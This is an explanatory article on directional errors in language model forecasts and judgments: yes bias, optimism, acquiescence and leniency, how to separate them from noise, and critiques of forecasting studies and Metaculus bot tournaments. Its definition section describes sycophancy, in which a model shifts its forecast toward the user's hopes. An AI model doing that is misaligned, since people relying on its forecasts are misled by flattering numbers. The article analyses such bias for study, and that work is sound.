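# Optimism, pessimism and agreement bias in language model forecasts and judgments

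## What does it mean for a forecast or judgment to lean one way?

People increasingly ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for judgments, such as the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, a mark for an essay, an opinion on a business plan, or whether a news story is good for a company's shares. The answers can be wrong in two ways. Directional bias is error that keeps the same sign on average, as when a model gives every start-up a chance of survival that is ten percentage points too high. Asking more questions or running the model more times does not remove it. Noise is variation with no consistent sign, as when a model gives the same start-up a 55% chance in one run and 65% in the next, and it shrinks when someone averages many answers.

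Researchers have looked for leans toward answering "yes", predicting good outcomes, favoring what the user hopes for and giving high marks. They have used "optimism" for more than one of these, which causes a lot of confusion.

### How a model comes to state a number

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Post-training then turns the model into a helpful assistant, largely using example instructions and people's ratings of its answers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter through this procedure. That is a reason to look for a lean, but it isn't enough to predict the lean's direction.

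Users get a probability from a model by asking for one, and researchers usually take the forecast from the model's written reply. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes converting "I estimate a 20% chance" to 0.2. How a model arrives at such a number is only partly understood. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied models rating their confidence in their own answers, mostly to trivia questions. When the researchers altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after the answer, before the request for a rating, the stated confidence rose or fell to match. The model had apparently formed an assessment while answering and used it later, and this assessment contained more than the probabilities of the words in the answer. Confidence in a trivia answer differs from the chance of a future event,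 so the finding applies only loosely to forecasts, but it is evidence against treating stated numbers as meaningless.

Forecasting systems add further steps. The system used in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) searches the web, picks the factors that matter most, weighs the evidence on each, and then writes a probability. The instructions also shape the result. Under one prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, the model may move away from the base rate (how often events of that kind happen) only as far as the evidence justifies. It must give a number rather than answer "uncertain", and it may not forecast 0 or 1 unless the event is impossible or certain.

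The same prompt can give different numbers because of sampling, in which software picks each piece of text partly at random, using probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely piece. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why commercial services return varying answers even then. A server processes users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Web search adds more variation. In Reber and colleagues' forecasts of world events, each run did its own searches and could find different evidence. For a set of basketball games, they avoided this variation by writing the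 scouting reports in advance.

The scatter between repeated forecasts can be small. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make a forecast from each of 6,075 survey responses three times, with identical input each time. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses, and very little was between repeated calls. The paper used the mean of the three calls, which is a sensible way to reduce scatter but can't correct an error that all three share.

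### Five ways to lean

Suppose that the founder of a small company asks a model about its prospects.

*Yes bias* means overestimating how likely the events asked about are to happen, whether they are good or bad. A model with yes bias would overestimate the probability that a firm will fail within five years, that it will sign a large customer by June, and that a competitor will sue it. We could eventually detect the bias by comparing the model's forecasts for many such firms with what happened to them.

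*Optimism* means giving good outcomes too high a probability, and bad ones too low, compared with how often they occur. An optimistic forecast overestimates the chance of the large customer and underestimates the chances of failure and the lawsuit. Pessimism is the reverse.

*Acquiescence* means affirming whatever statement or outcome the question puts forward, however it is worded. If an acquiescent model is asked "Will the firm fail?" and then, in a fresh conversation, "Will the firm survive?", it leans toward yes both times, and the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Acquiescence is easy to confuse with yes bias and may be one of its causes. Researchers can detect acquiescence before the outcome is known, by reversing the question, but to detect yes bias they have to compare forecasts with events. A model could also have yes bias without acquiescence, for example if it overrates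 how often dramatic things happen, however the question is phrased.

A model that favours the word "yes" or the word "no", whatever that word implies, isn't acquiescing. To account for this, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same legal questions to models in several forms. One was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" is the answer that expresses agreement.

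*Sycophancy* means shifting an answer toward the user's view, hopes or self-image. For example, a sycophantic model raises its forecast of a company's survival when the founder mentions having put their savings into it. If the user were an investor who had already called the plan hopeless, the same tendency would lower the forecast. The direction of sycophancy therefore depends on the user, so one can test for it by keeping the company the same and changing the user. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) makes a check of this kind by writing the same scenarios about "a person", "you" and "your friend".

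*Leniency* means giving work or conduct better marks than a sound standard would give. A model is lenient, for example, if it gives a founder's business plan eight out of ten when careful investors would have given it five. No later event settles what the plan deserved, so a claim of leniency is only as good as the standard behind it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models mark the same outputs. The judges differed from one another two to four times as much as a single judge differed from itself over repeated runs. On one measure, one judge averaged 0.898 and another 0.823. That gap is too steady to be noise, but nobody can tell from the marks alone whether the first judge was lenient or the second harsh.

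These leans can act in opposite directions. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60 in every 100 firms like the founder's fail within five years, and that each lean shifts the forecast by ten percentage points.

| Forecaster | "Will it fail?" | "Will it survive?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Yes bias, from acquiescence | 70% | 50% | 120% |
| Optimism | 50% | 50% | 100% |
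| Both leans together | 60% | 60% | 120% |

If a model's yes bias and optimism each shift its forecasts by 10 points, the errors cancel on "Will it fail?", because yes bias raises the forecast and optimism lowers it. A researcher who asked only about failure would conclude that the model was unbiased. On "Will it survive?", both raise the forecast, making it 20 points too high.

The last column also matters, but optimism alone doesn't show up there, because 50% and 50% are consistent with each other even though both are wrong. Cho and Koshiyama introduce their benchmark with a model that rates a start-up's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. They call the missing 15 points a distortion, which is correct if failure just means not succeeding, since the two numbers can't then both be right. But the gap doesn't establish that the model is optimistic. It was too optimistic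 about failure if the correct figures were 70% and 30%, but too pessimistic about success if they were 85% and 15%. Only the record of comparable firms could show which was the case.

### Where the words come from

Psychologists studied optimism and acquiescence in people long before language models could answer questions. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. Overall, they rated their chances as above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. Sharot (2011), in *The Optimism Bias*, argued more broadly that people overestimate the likelihood of good events and underestimate the likelihood of bad ones, such as divorce and cancer. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, suggested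 how this bias might persist, based on an experiment in which participants changed their beliefs more after better-than-expected news than after worse-than-expected news.

The finding is less secure than its fame suggests, because Weinstein's method compares people with each other and can show optimism where there is none. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. They imagine people who know their own futures perfectly and who rate their risk of lung cancer against the average person's, on a scale from −3 to +3. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3, and the other 94% circle −1, a little below average. The mean is −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism although nobody has made a mistake. In five studies that controlled for such effects, Harris and colleagues found no optimism. These results don't rule out forecasts that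 are rosier than events, which is the kind of optimism that matters for a model's probabilities.

Acquiescence is better established. Krosnick (1999) defined it in *Survey Research*, a review of survey methods, as the tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, regardless of content. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. He put the average effect at about 10%. Some psychologists attribute acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and some sociologists to deference toward the interviewer. Krosnick thought lack of effort fit the evidence better, because people look first for reasons to agree, and those who are tired or unmotivated stop there. Language models don't tire of answering questions, so if they do acquiesce,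 it must be for another reason.

### Errors without a direction of their own

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70 in every 100 of them happen. Two common failures of calibration favour neither "yes" nor "no". Hedging puts forecasts too close to 50%, and overconfidence puts them too far from it. A hedger would give the founder's firm perhaps a 55% chance of failing. That looks mildly optimistic only because failure was the more likely outcome.

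Hedging can look like yes bias when errors are averaged over a set of questions. The usual measure of yes bias is the mean signed error, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. If a forecaster answers 50% to each of 100 questions and 20 of the events happen, the error is plus 30 points. If every question is reworded as its opposite, 80 of the events happen and the same answers give an error of minus 30. The forecaster has no preference for "yes" in either case; the sign comes from the choice of questions. Harris and colleagues describe a milder form of this in people, which they call base rate regression. The probability scale stops at 0 and 100, so an honest but imprecise guess about a 2% event has far more room to err upward than downward. As a result, people on average overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of common ones. A hedging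 model will likewise appear to have a yes bias on any list of questions in which most events do not happen.

The Brier score, the most common score for forecasts, doesn't show which way a forecaster leans. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses it to compare models with markets and crowds. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Squaring removes the sign of the gap, so a model that is always too high can get the same score as one that is always too low. Cho and Koshiyama make the same criticism of calibration scores in general.

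Discrimination is separate from lean. It is how much higher a forecaster's average probability is for events that happened than for events that did not. If those averages are 65% and 35%, discrimination is 30 points. Adding ten points to every forecast raises both averages equally, so discrimination stays at 30. A model can therefore be good at telling strong firms from weak ones and still lean one way.

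Tests on past events can suffer from look-ahead bias, which occurs when the outcome a model is asked to forecast was already in its training text. The test then measures memory, and may not reveal any lean the model has when it doesn't know the outcome. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's stated knowledge cutoff, but they concede that this cannot prove the outcomes were absent from training. Reber and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before the events took place.

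### Why the direction matters

If a thousand founders each misjudge their own firm, some will guess too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out for a bank that lends to all of them. If the bank instead runs all thousand applications through one model that leans, every forecast is shifted in the same direction and the shift doesn't cancel out. Cho and Koshiyama make this point about software built on a model, which inherits the model's lean by default.

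The harm from a consistent lean depends on how people use the forecast. An investor who backs the five most promising firms out of a hundred is not harmed if the model adds ten points to every firm's chance of survival, because the ranking stays the same. But a bank that uses the same model and lends to every firm with an estimated chance of at least 60% will also lend to every firm whose real chance is between 50% and 60%. Running the model ten times on each application would not prevent this.

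## How is a directional error told apart from random noise?

A single forecast can't show whether a model's errors lean in one direction. If a model gives the founder's firm a 70% chance of failing and the firm survives, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have been right and the firm lucky. To detect a directional error, researchers need many questions with known outcomes, and they must keep the signs of the errors. They can do this with the mean signed error, b, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. If a model's forecasts average 45% and 35% of the events happen, b is +0.10, so the forecasts were ten percentage points too high on average.

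### The part of miscalibration that has a direction

To see where a forecaster goes wrong, researchers group similar forecasts into bins, such as those near 30% or those near 70%. In each bin, let d be the average forecast minus the frequency with which the events happened. A well-calibrated forecaster has a d close to zero in every bin. The Brier score penalizes miscalibration by adding the average of d² over the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. The rest of the score depends on how uncertain the events were and how well the forecasts separate those that happened from those that didn't.

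Squaring d discards its sign, but a little algebra recovers it. The weighted average of d over the bins is simply b. So write each bin's d as b + r, where r is how far that bin departs from the average. Then d² = b² + 2br + r². When we average over the bins, the middle term disappears, because b is the same everywhere and r averages to zero. What remains is:

calibration error = b² + variance of d across bins

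The b² term measures the part of miscalibration that has an overall direction, and the variance measures the rest, as when a forecaster's low forecasts are too low and the high ones too high.

Three imaginary forecasters show why the split is needed. Each answers 100 questions, 50 with a low number and 50 with a high one.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events happen | d in each bin | b | Calibration error | Average absolute error |
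|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% and 70% | 10% and 50% | +0.2 and +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| B | 10% and 90% | 30% and 70% | −0.2 and +0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| C | 30% or 70%, at random | 50% and 50% | −0.2 and +0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A is 20 points too high throughout, so all of A's calibration error is b². B is overconfident but has no lean in either direction. The usual summary figures don't distinguish A from B, including the average absolute error in the last column, known in the literature as expected calibration error.

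When a paper reports both b and the average absolute error, readers can compare them to estimate how much of the miscalibration is in one direction. The average absolute error is never smaller than the absolute value of b, and the two are equal only when every bin errs in the same direction.

Another weakness of unsigned measures is that chance inflates them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions, ten in each of ten bins. The observed frequency in a bin will typically differ from the true one by about 13 percentage points, so the calibration error will be near 0.017 instead of zero. Chance also affects b, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

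### What repeated runs add

C guesses at random about events with even chances. Its bins have the same errors as B's, so it looks overconfident too. C's high forecasts come true no more often than its low ones, but that doesn't prove randomness, because a forecaster with a fixed and worthless theory (say, that firms with short names succeed) would have the same record. To test for randomness, we have to ask the same questions again. B gives the same answers, while C often switches between 30% and 70%.

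Averaging repeated answers removes C's error. Averaging two runs halves the calibration error to 0.02, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.004. With many runs, C's average settles at the correct value of 50%. A's average stays 20 points too high. B's errors also remain, although they have no common direction.

A model's forecasts can contain a tilt common to all questions, an error specific to one question that recurs in every run, and scatter between runs. More runs reduce only the scatter. More questions reduce the effect of both the scatter and the question-specific errors on b, but don't reduce the tilt.

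*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random noise from recurring error in Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the problem. But different models' average errors on the same problem correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of this correlation, since an audit flagged only 5.5% of the problems and removing those changed the shared error by about 5%. The models had largely the same misconceptions, but this doesn't establish a directional error, because they could all overestimate one quantity and underestimate the next.

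Forecasts of events show something similar. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, averaging three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 lowered the average absolute calibration error only from 0.104 to 0.100, and averaging ten runs of Llama 3.3 70B lowered it from 0.119 to 0.099. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times on each of 965 questions. Taking the median of the five runs improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, so some of the error was random, but the calibration error fell only from 0.110 to 0.107. Most of these models' miscalibration was present in every run, though an unsigned measure can't show its direction.

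Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove scatter, because this can turn the scatter into fixed error. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 100% across the questions, so its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, which is right on three quarters of the questions, so the setting changes the quantity the test was meant to measure. Forecaster C at temperature zero would give one fixed wrong number per question, and repeated runs would no longer show that it was guessing.

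### Intercept and slope

Researchers can also describe miscalibration by the correction it needs. They usually work with log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about +2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. They then look for the two numbers c and k that best fit past outcomes in

logit(p′) = c + k · logit(p)

where p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. The method is known as Platt scaling. The intercept, c, moves every forecast the same way, and a model with yes bias needs a negative one. The slope, k, stretches forecasts away from 50% or pulls them toward it. A hedging model needs a k above 1, and an overconfident model a k below 1.

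B needs a shift of c = 0 and a slope of k = 0.39, which turns 10% into 30% and 90% into 70%. A needs c = −1.1 and k = 1.3. A's forecasts are 20 points too high everywhere, but a shift alone doesn't correct them because moving from 30% to 10% is a larger change in log-odds than moving from 70% to 50%. C needs k = 0, which replaces every forecast with 50%. This loses nothing because C's forecasts contain no knowledge. Averaging works better for a noisy forecaster who does know something, because a low slope shrinks the signal along with the noise.

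When most events are rare, it is hard to tell the intercept from the slope. Suppose a model gives 20% to each event on a long list and 8% of them happen. A pure shift (c = −1.0, k = 1) corrects this, and so does a pure stretch (c = 0, k = 1.73). The shift is right if the model has a yes bias, and the stretch is right if it hedges toward 50%, but the list can't show which is true. The choice matters because the shift would lower a forecast of 80% to 59%, while the stretch would raise it to 92%. Asking whether each event will *fail* to happen helps somewhat. A model that hedges would answer 80%, while a model with a yes bias and the same error in log-odds would answer about 97%.

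A negative c does not prove that a model has yes bias either. If events happen 10% of the time and an overconfident model's forecasts are centred correctly but spread too widely, the correction has to pull them toward 10%, not 50%. With k = 0.5, this requires a c of −1.1, even though the correction leaves a forecast of 10% unchanged. Checking what the fitted correction does to a forecast near the base rate is safer than interpreting c by itself.

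Some forecasting systems leave out the intercept on the theory that language models mainly hedge. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests this approach with a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) on forecasts averaged over several model answers. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154, and the squared inconsistency between forecasts for a question and its negation rose by 61%. Hedging wasn't the main problem with those forecasts, but the test can't show whether an intercept would have helped.

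One pair of numbers may also fit badly when there are many kinds of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate offset to c for each of nine question sources, because its model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Overconfidence would normally call for a different slope, but an offset can still work if the base rates differ between sources, for the reason just given.

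### Bias, information and noise

Noise is harder to estimate in people than in models, because a person asked the same question twice won't give two independent answers. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) estimate it from many people's forecasts on many questions. They explain their three components with the example of a forecaster who has to give the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which is 25%.

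- If she learns the result of the first toss, she answers 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts vary, but the variation is *information*, because it follows the outcome.
- If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, her forecasts average 30%. That is *bias*.
- If somebody tells her the result of an unrelated toss and she takes it for the first one, she again answers 0% or 50%, but now the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. That is *noise*.

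In the full model, every event has a hidden score Z\*, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster forms an impression Z of this score from the evidence. Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z\*. Information is the covariance of Z with Z\*, which ranges from 0 (no knowledge) to 1 (perfect knowledge), and noise is the remaining variance of Z. The forecaster is unaware of any bias or noise, and so states the probability that would be correct if there were none. Satopää and colleagues calculate how much each component contributes to the Brier score. The result depends on the order in which they remove the components, so they average over all six orders.

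They applied this to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events from 2011 to 2015. They first rescored every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, because the sign of the bias would otherwise have depended on the wording. About 19% of the changes happened. Untrained individuals had an upward bias of 0.46 and noise of 0.91. The "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year, had a bias close to zero and noise of 0.28. Removing all noise would have cut each comparison group's Brier score by about half, and removing all bias would have cut it by between a sixth and a third. The researchers had designed training in probability to reduce bias, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

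In this model, noise alone can produce a positive b, so these biases should not be read as percentage points. With the estimates for untrained individuals, the formulas imply an average forecast of about 38% for events that happen 19% of the time. Setting the bias to zero and keeping the noise still gives an average of about 26%. The noise is symmetric on the hidden scale but not in percentages, which produces the base rate regression that Harris and colleagues described. This also limits how much averaging helps. A plain average removed C's noise because that noise was symmetric in percentage points. When the noise is symmetric on a scale like log-odds, the average of the percentages stays too high, and taking the median or averaging the log-odds works better.

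The model's "noise" is also broader than scatter between runs. It covers everything in a forecast that is unrelated to the outcome, including lasting misjudgments about particular questions, and Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise as well. In a companion paper on crowds, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), they found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. But people in a crowd have different misconceptions, which partly cancel, while runs of one language model share the same ones. A high noise estimate for a language model therefore doesn't mean that averaging more runs will help much.

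Satopää and Philip Tetlock, who both helped invent the method, also co-wrote the GPT-OSS-120B study, which applies the decomposition to a language model. Turtel and colleagues trained versions of the model on 7,076 questions about real events, using five different scoring rules as rewards. They then tested each version on the 965 held-out questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". Every version improved, and reduced bias made the largest estimated contribution under all five rules. With the Brier score as the reward, less bias lowered the original model's Brier score by 5.8%, more information by 3.7% and less noise by 0.4%, which is a different pattern from the human one.

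These percentages describe the improvement, so we can't use them to work out how much of the original model's error was bias. The comparison also uses only the size of the bias, not its sign. But the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often, and most of the events didn't happen, so the original model had probably been forecasting too high. This evidence comes from one model, though, and for three of the five rules the result comes from a single training run.

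### How many questions it takes

Even a perfect forecaster's b will be above or below zero on any particular list of questions, because the outcomes involve luck. If events happen 35% of the time, the standard deviation of a single outcome is √(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.48. Over n independent questions, the standard error of b is about 0.48/√n. A five-point tilt reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors when the standard error is 2.5 points, which takes about 360 questions. A ten-point tilt needs about 90 questions and a two-point tilt about 2,300.

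Good forecasts reduce these numbers a little because they leave less of the outcome to chance. For a model with a Brier score of 0.16, detecting the five-point tilt would take about 250 questions. However, 360 questions give only an even chance of detecting a true tilt of exactly five points, because half of all samples will show a smaller tilt and miss the threshold. An 80% chance requires about 710 questions, by the power formula that Miller recommends.

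In a study with 31 questions, the standard error is 8.6 points, so even a tilt of 15 points would fall short of the threshold. Running the model 100 times on each question produces 3,100 forecasts, but there are still only 31 outcomes. Putting 3,100 into the formula therefore gives a standard error of 0.86 points, which is ten times too small. Miller explains that the correct procedure is to average the runs for each question first and then treat the 31 averages as the data. For C, even an unlimited number of runs would lower the variance of b by only 14%, because most of it comes from the outcomes.

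*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a paper on testing AI-written code, notes that more runs do remove the uncertainty if someone cares only about a model's performance on one fixed set of problems, because the only uncertainty then is scatter between runs. In forecasting, reruns can establish a model's average forecast on those 31 questions as precisely as anyone likes, but they can't establish that its forecasts would be too high on the next 31.

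The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times the naive estimate. At that ratio, a researcher needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. Forecasting lists have the same problem, since one surprising election result can settle twenty questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions takes less data than measuring either model's b, because the outcomes are the same for both and cancel out. The difference between their b values is just the difference between their average forecasts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in such comparisons, scatter between runs typically matters more than the choice of questions, so extra runs are worthwhile. The comparison shows which model forecasts higher, but not whether either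 forecasts too high.

The same advantage explains why 60 scenarios were enough for Cho and Koshiyama. Their score uses only a model's own probabilities of success and failure, not real outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an average score of +10 points, which varied by about 7 points from scenario to scenario, giving a standard error of about one point. A test against 60 real outcomes would have had a standard error of about six points, although only that kind of test could show whether the model's forecasts were wrong about the world.

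### Three models and 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models from different companies make the same forecasting errors. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and the average correlation across the three pairs of models was 0.77. Spiro concluded that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

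The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because the same outcome is subtracted from every forecast of an event. Suppose two copies of forecaster C each flip their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%. They share no information or misconceptions, and neither has a tilt. Yet both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each copy's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's figure.

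This also applies to better forecasters. Suppose two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, each has a Brier score of 0.16, and 35% of events happen. Their errors will correlate at 0.58 even if their forecasts are uncorrelated, and at 0.79 if their forecasts correlate at 0.5. Spiro compares his 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research on crowds. That range is probably the wrong comparison, because by this arithmetic the errors of two people forecasting the same yes/no questions would normally correlate more strongly than that too, unless both people were very accurate.

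The correlation doesn't measure a shared bias toward high or low forecasts, because the formula subtracts each model's average error before comparing the models' errors. Adding 20 points to every forecast from all three models (ignoring the limit at 100%) would leave the correlation at 0.77.

The evidence for a tilt is elsewhere in Spiro's paper. The mean signed errors were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini. If the 568 questions are treated as independent, the models' Brier scores imply that these errors are between four and eight standard errors above zero. The average absolute calibration errors were only slightly larger, at 0.079 for Claude and 0.149 for Gemini, so nearly all of the miscalibration was upward. GPT-4o's was 0.115, slightly less than its mean signed error, which should be impossible. This is probably because the bins used midpoints instead of average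 forecasts. Spiro also reports that when a model forecast around 50%, the events typically happened less than half the time. He calls this overconfidence, but a forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, where the slope has no effect, so the error there comes from the intercept.

So the three models forecast too high on these questions. It is harder to judge how much of b comes from hedging, because Spiro doesn't report the share of questions that resolved "yes". Look-ahead bias is also likely, and he flagged 27% of the questions because all three models had been extremely confident and right. Leaked outcomes would make the tilt look smaller than it is.

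Spiro's comparison with people has the same problem of shared outcomes. Across five topics, the Metaculus community's mean signed errors before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the models, and he infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. On technology questions, people were 25 points too high, and so were the models, but there were only 16 such questions from that period. If a few more of them resolved "no" than anyone could have expected, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology, even if the models had inherited no bias.

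A sounder test compares how often forecasters are wrong together with how often that would be expected, given the difficulty of the questions and their own accuracy. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) does this for people in the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters who had received the same training were wrong together no more often than expected. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people from different teams. Another test is to check how much an additional model contributes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading models make such similar forecasts that adding another contributes little, while xAI's Grok 4 helped more than most because its forecasts were less like the others'. Spiro may therefore be right that consulting three models is not like consulting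 three independent people. But the similarity could come from good information the models share as easily as from shared mistakes, and it does not show whether any shared error is optimistic or pessimistic.

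## Do models forecast "yes" too often in forecasting tournaments?

The three models Spiro tested gave events too high a probability, but he asked about them after the outcomes were known. Forecasting tournaments are a cleaner test because nobody knows the answers yet. Most of the evidence comes from Metaculus, the forecasting site where Spiro got his questions. Since 2024 it has also run tournaments for bots, programs that send each question to one or more language models, usually with recent news, and submit the resulting forecast. Ten people with excellent forecasting records, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer some of the same questions.

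The early tournaments contain several signs of yes bias, most of them weak. The best bots have since become about as accurate as the Pros, but the published analyses now include much less about the direction of the bots' errors.

### Thirty-one questions and twelve models

The first tournament result was about accuracy only. Schoenegger and Park (2023) compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a crowd of human forecasters and found that GPT-4 was not significantly more accurate than answering 50% to every question. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) then tested a crowd of 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions ranged from Middle Eastern conflicts to Indian air quality, and the models were given each one within 48 hours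 of its opening. The median of the models' forecasts on each question had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the 925 human participants.

The models' 1,007 forecasts averaged 57.35%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened, so the forecasts were about 12 points too high on average. Schoenegger and colleagues call this an acquiescence effect. However, they never reversed a question to see whether the models would affirm the opposite, so their results show a bias toward "yes" but don't identify its cause.

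With 31 outcomes, the standard error is about 9 points. The 12-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The paper reports a t-value of 86 for a test of whether the average forecast is above 50%. The published mean and standard deviation give about 11 for that test and about 87 for a test against 0%, so the reported value probably comes from testing against 0% by mistake. Even 11 is too high, because it treats 1,007 forecasts as independent when they concern only 31 questions. The test also compares the forecasts with 50% rather than with what happened.

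Hedging can't explain this result, because it would have left the average forecast a little below 50%. Either the models leaned toward "yes", or the events were more than 45% likely on average and unusually few of them happened.

### The third quarter of 2024

Metaculus held its first bot tournament from July to September 2024, with 55 bots. The analysts picked the nine bots that had done best on questions that Metaculus's professional forecasters (Pros) had not answered. They then compared the median forecast of those nine with the median forecast of the ten Pros on 113 other questions. The Pros were significantly more accurate.

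The analysts also sorted the bot team's forecasts from lowest to highest, split them into five equal groups, and checked how often the events in each group happened. In every group, events happened noticeably less often than the bots forecast. For example, events that the bots put at 29% happened 12% of the time. Metaculus concluded that the bots had a "positive bias".

If the 113 questions were divided evenly, each group had about 23. Forecasts of 29% imply that six or seven of those events would happen, but about three did, a gap of 1.8 standard errors. Prices in real-money markets can show a similar pattern. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper on automated model-building whose software began as a forecasting system, examined 178 resolved contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. Of the 33 contracts priced between 20% and 30%, 12% resolved "yes", which is 1.7 standard errors below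 the price. This was the largest gap among ten groups, and the largest of ten gaps can be sizeable by chance. *Winning by Peeking* concludes that the results fit the well-known tendency of bettors to overpay for long shots, but that 178 markets are too few to establish it. The bots' result at 29% is similarly uncertain, although the rest of their calibration curve gives it some support.

On the five questions where the bots lost most to the Pros, the bots had forecast between 70% and 75%, the Pros had forecast much lower probabilities, and none of the events happened. This suggests that the bots lean towards "yes", but five questions are very few. About two thirds of Metaculus questions resolve "no", so five picked at random would all resolve "no" about 13% of the time.

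The bots were also worse than the Pros at distinguishing questions that resolved "yes" from those that resolved "no". Their discrimination was 21 points, compared with 36 for the Pros, and correcting a lean toward "yes" would not have closed that gap.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

One of Metaculus's tests in that tournament didn't depend on outcomes at all. It measured scope sensitivity, which is whether a forecaster gives a narrow claim a suitably smaller probability than a broad one. In one set, Metaculus asked about the total value of all cryptocurrencies on September 29, 2024:

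- A: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
- B: Will it be more than $2 trillion?
- C: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

B and C can't both happen, and A happens exactly when one of them does, so the probabilities of B and C should add up to the probability of A. On average, the Pros' probabilities for B and C added up to 1.02 times their probability for A. The bot team's added up to 1.24 times, and most individual bots did considerably worse.

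If a bot with the team's ratio gives A 60%, its forecasts for B and C add up to about 74%. If 60% is right, the two narrow forecasts are a combined 14 points too high. The test can't show this, because the forecast for A might be too low instead.

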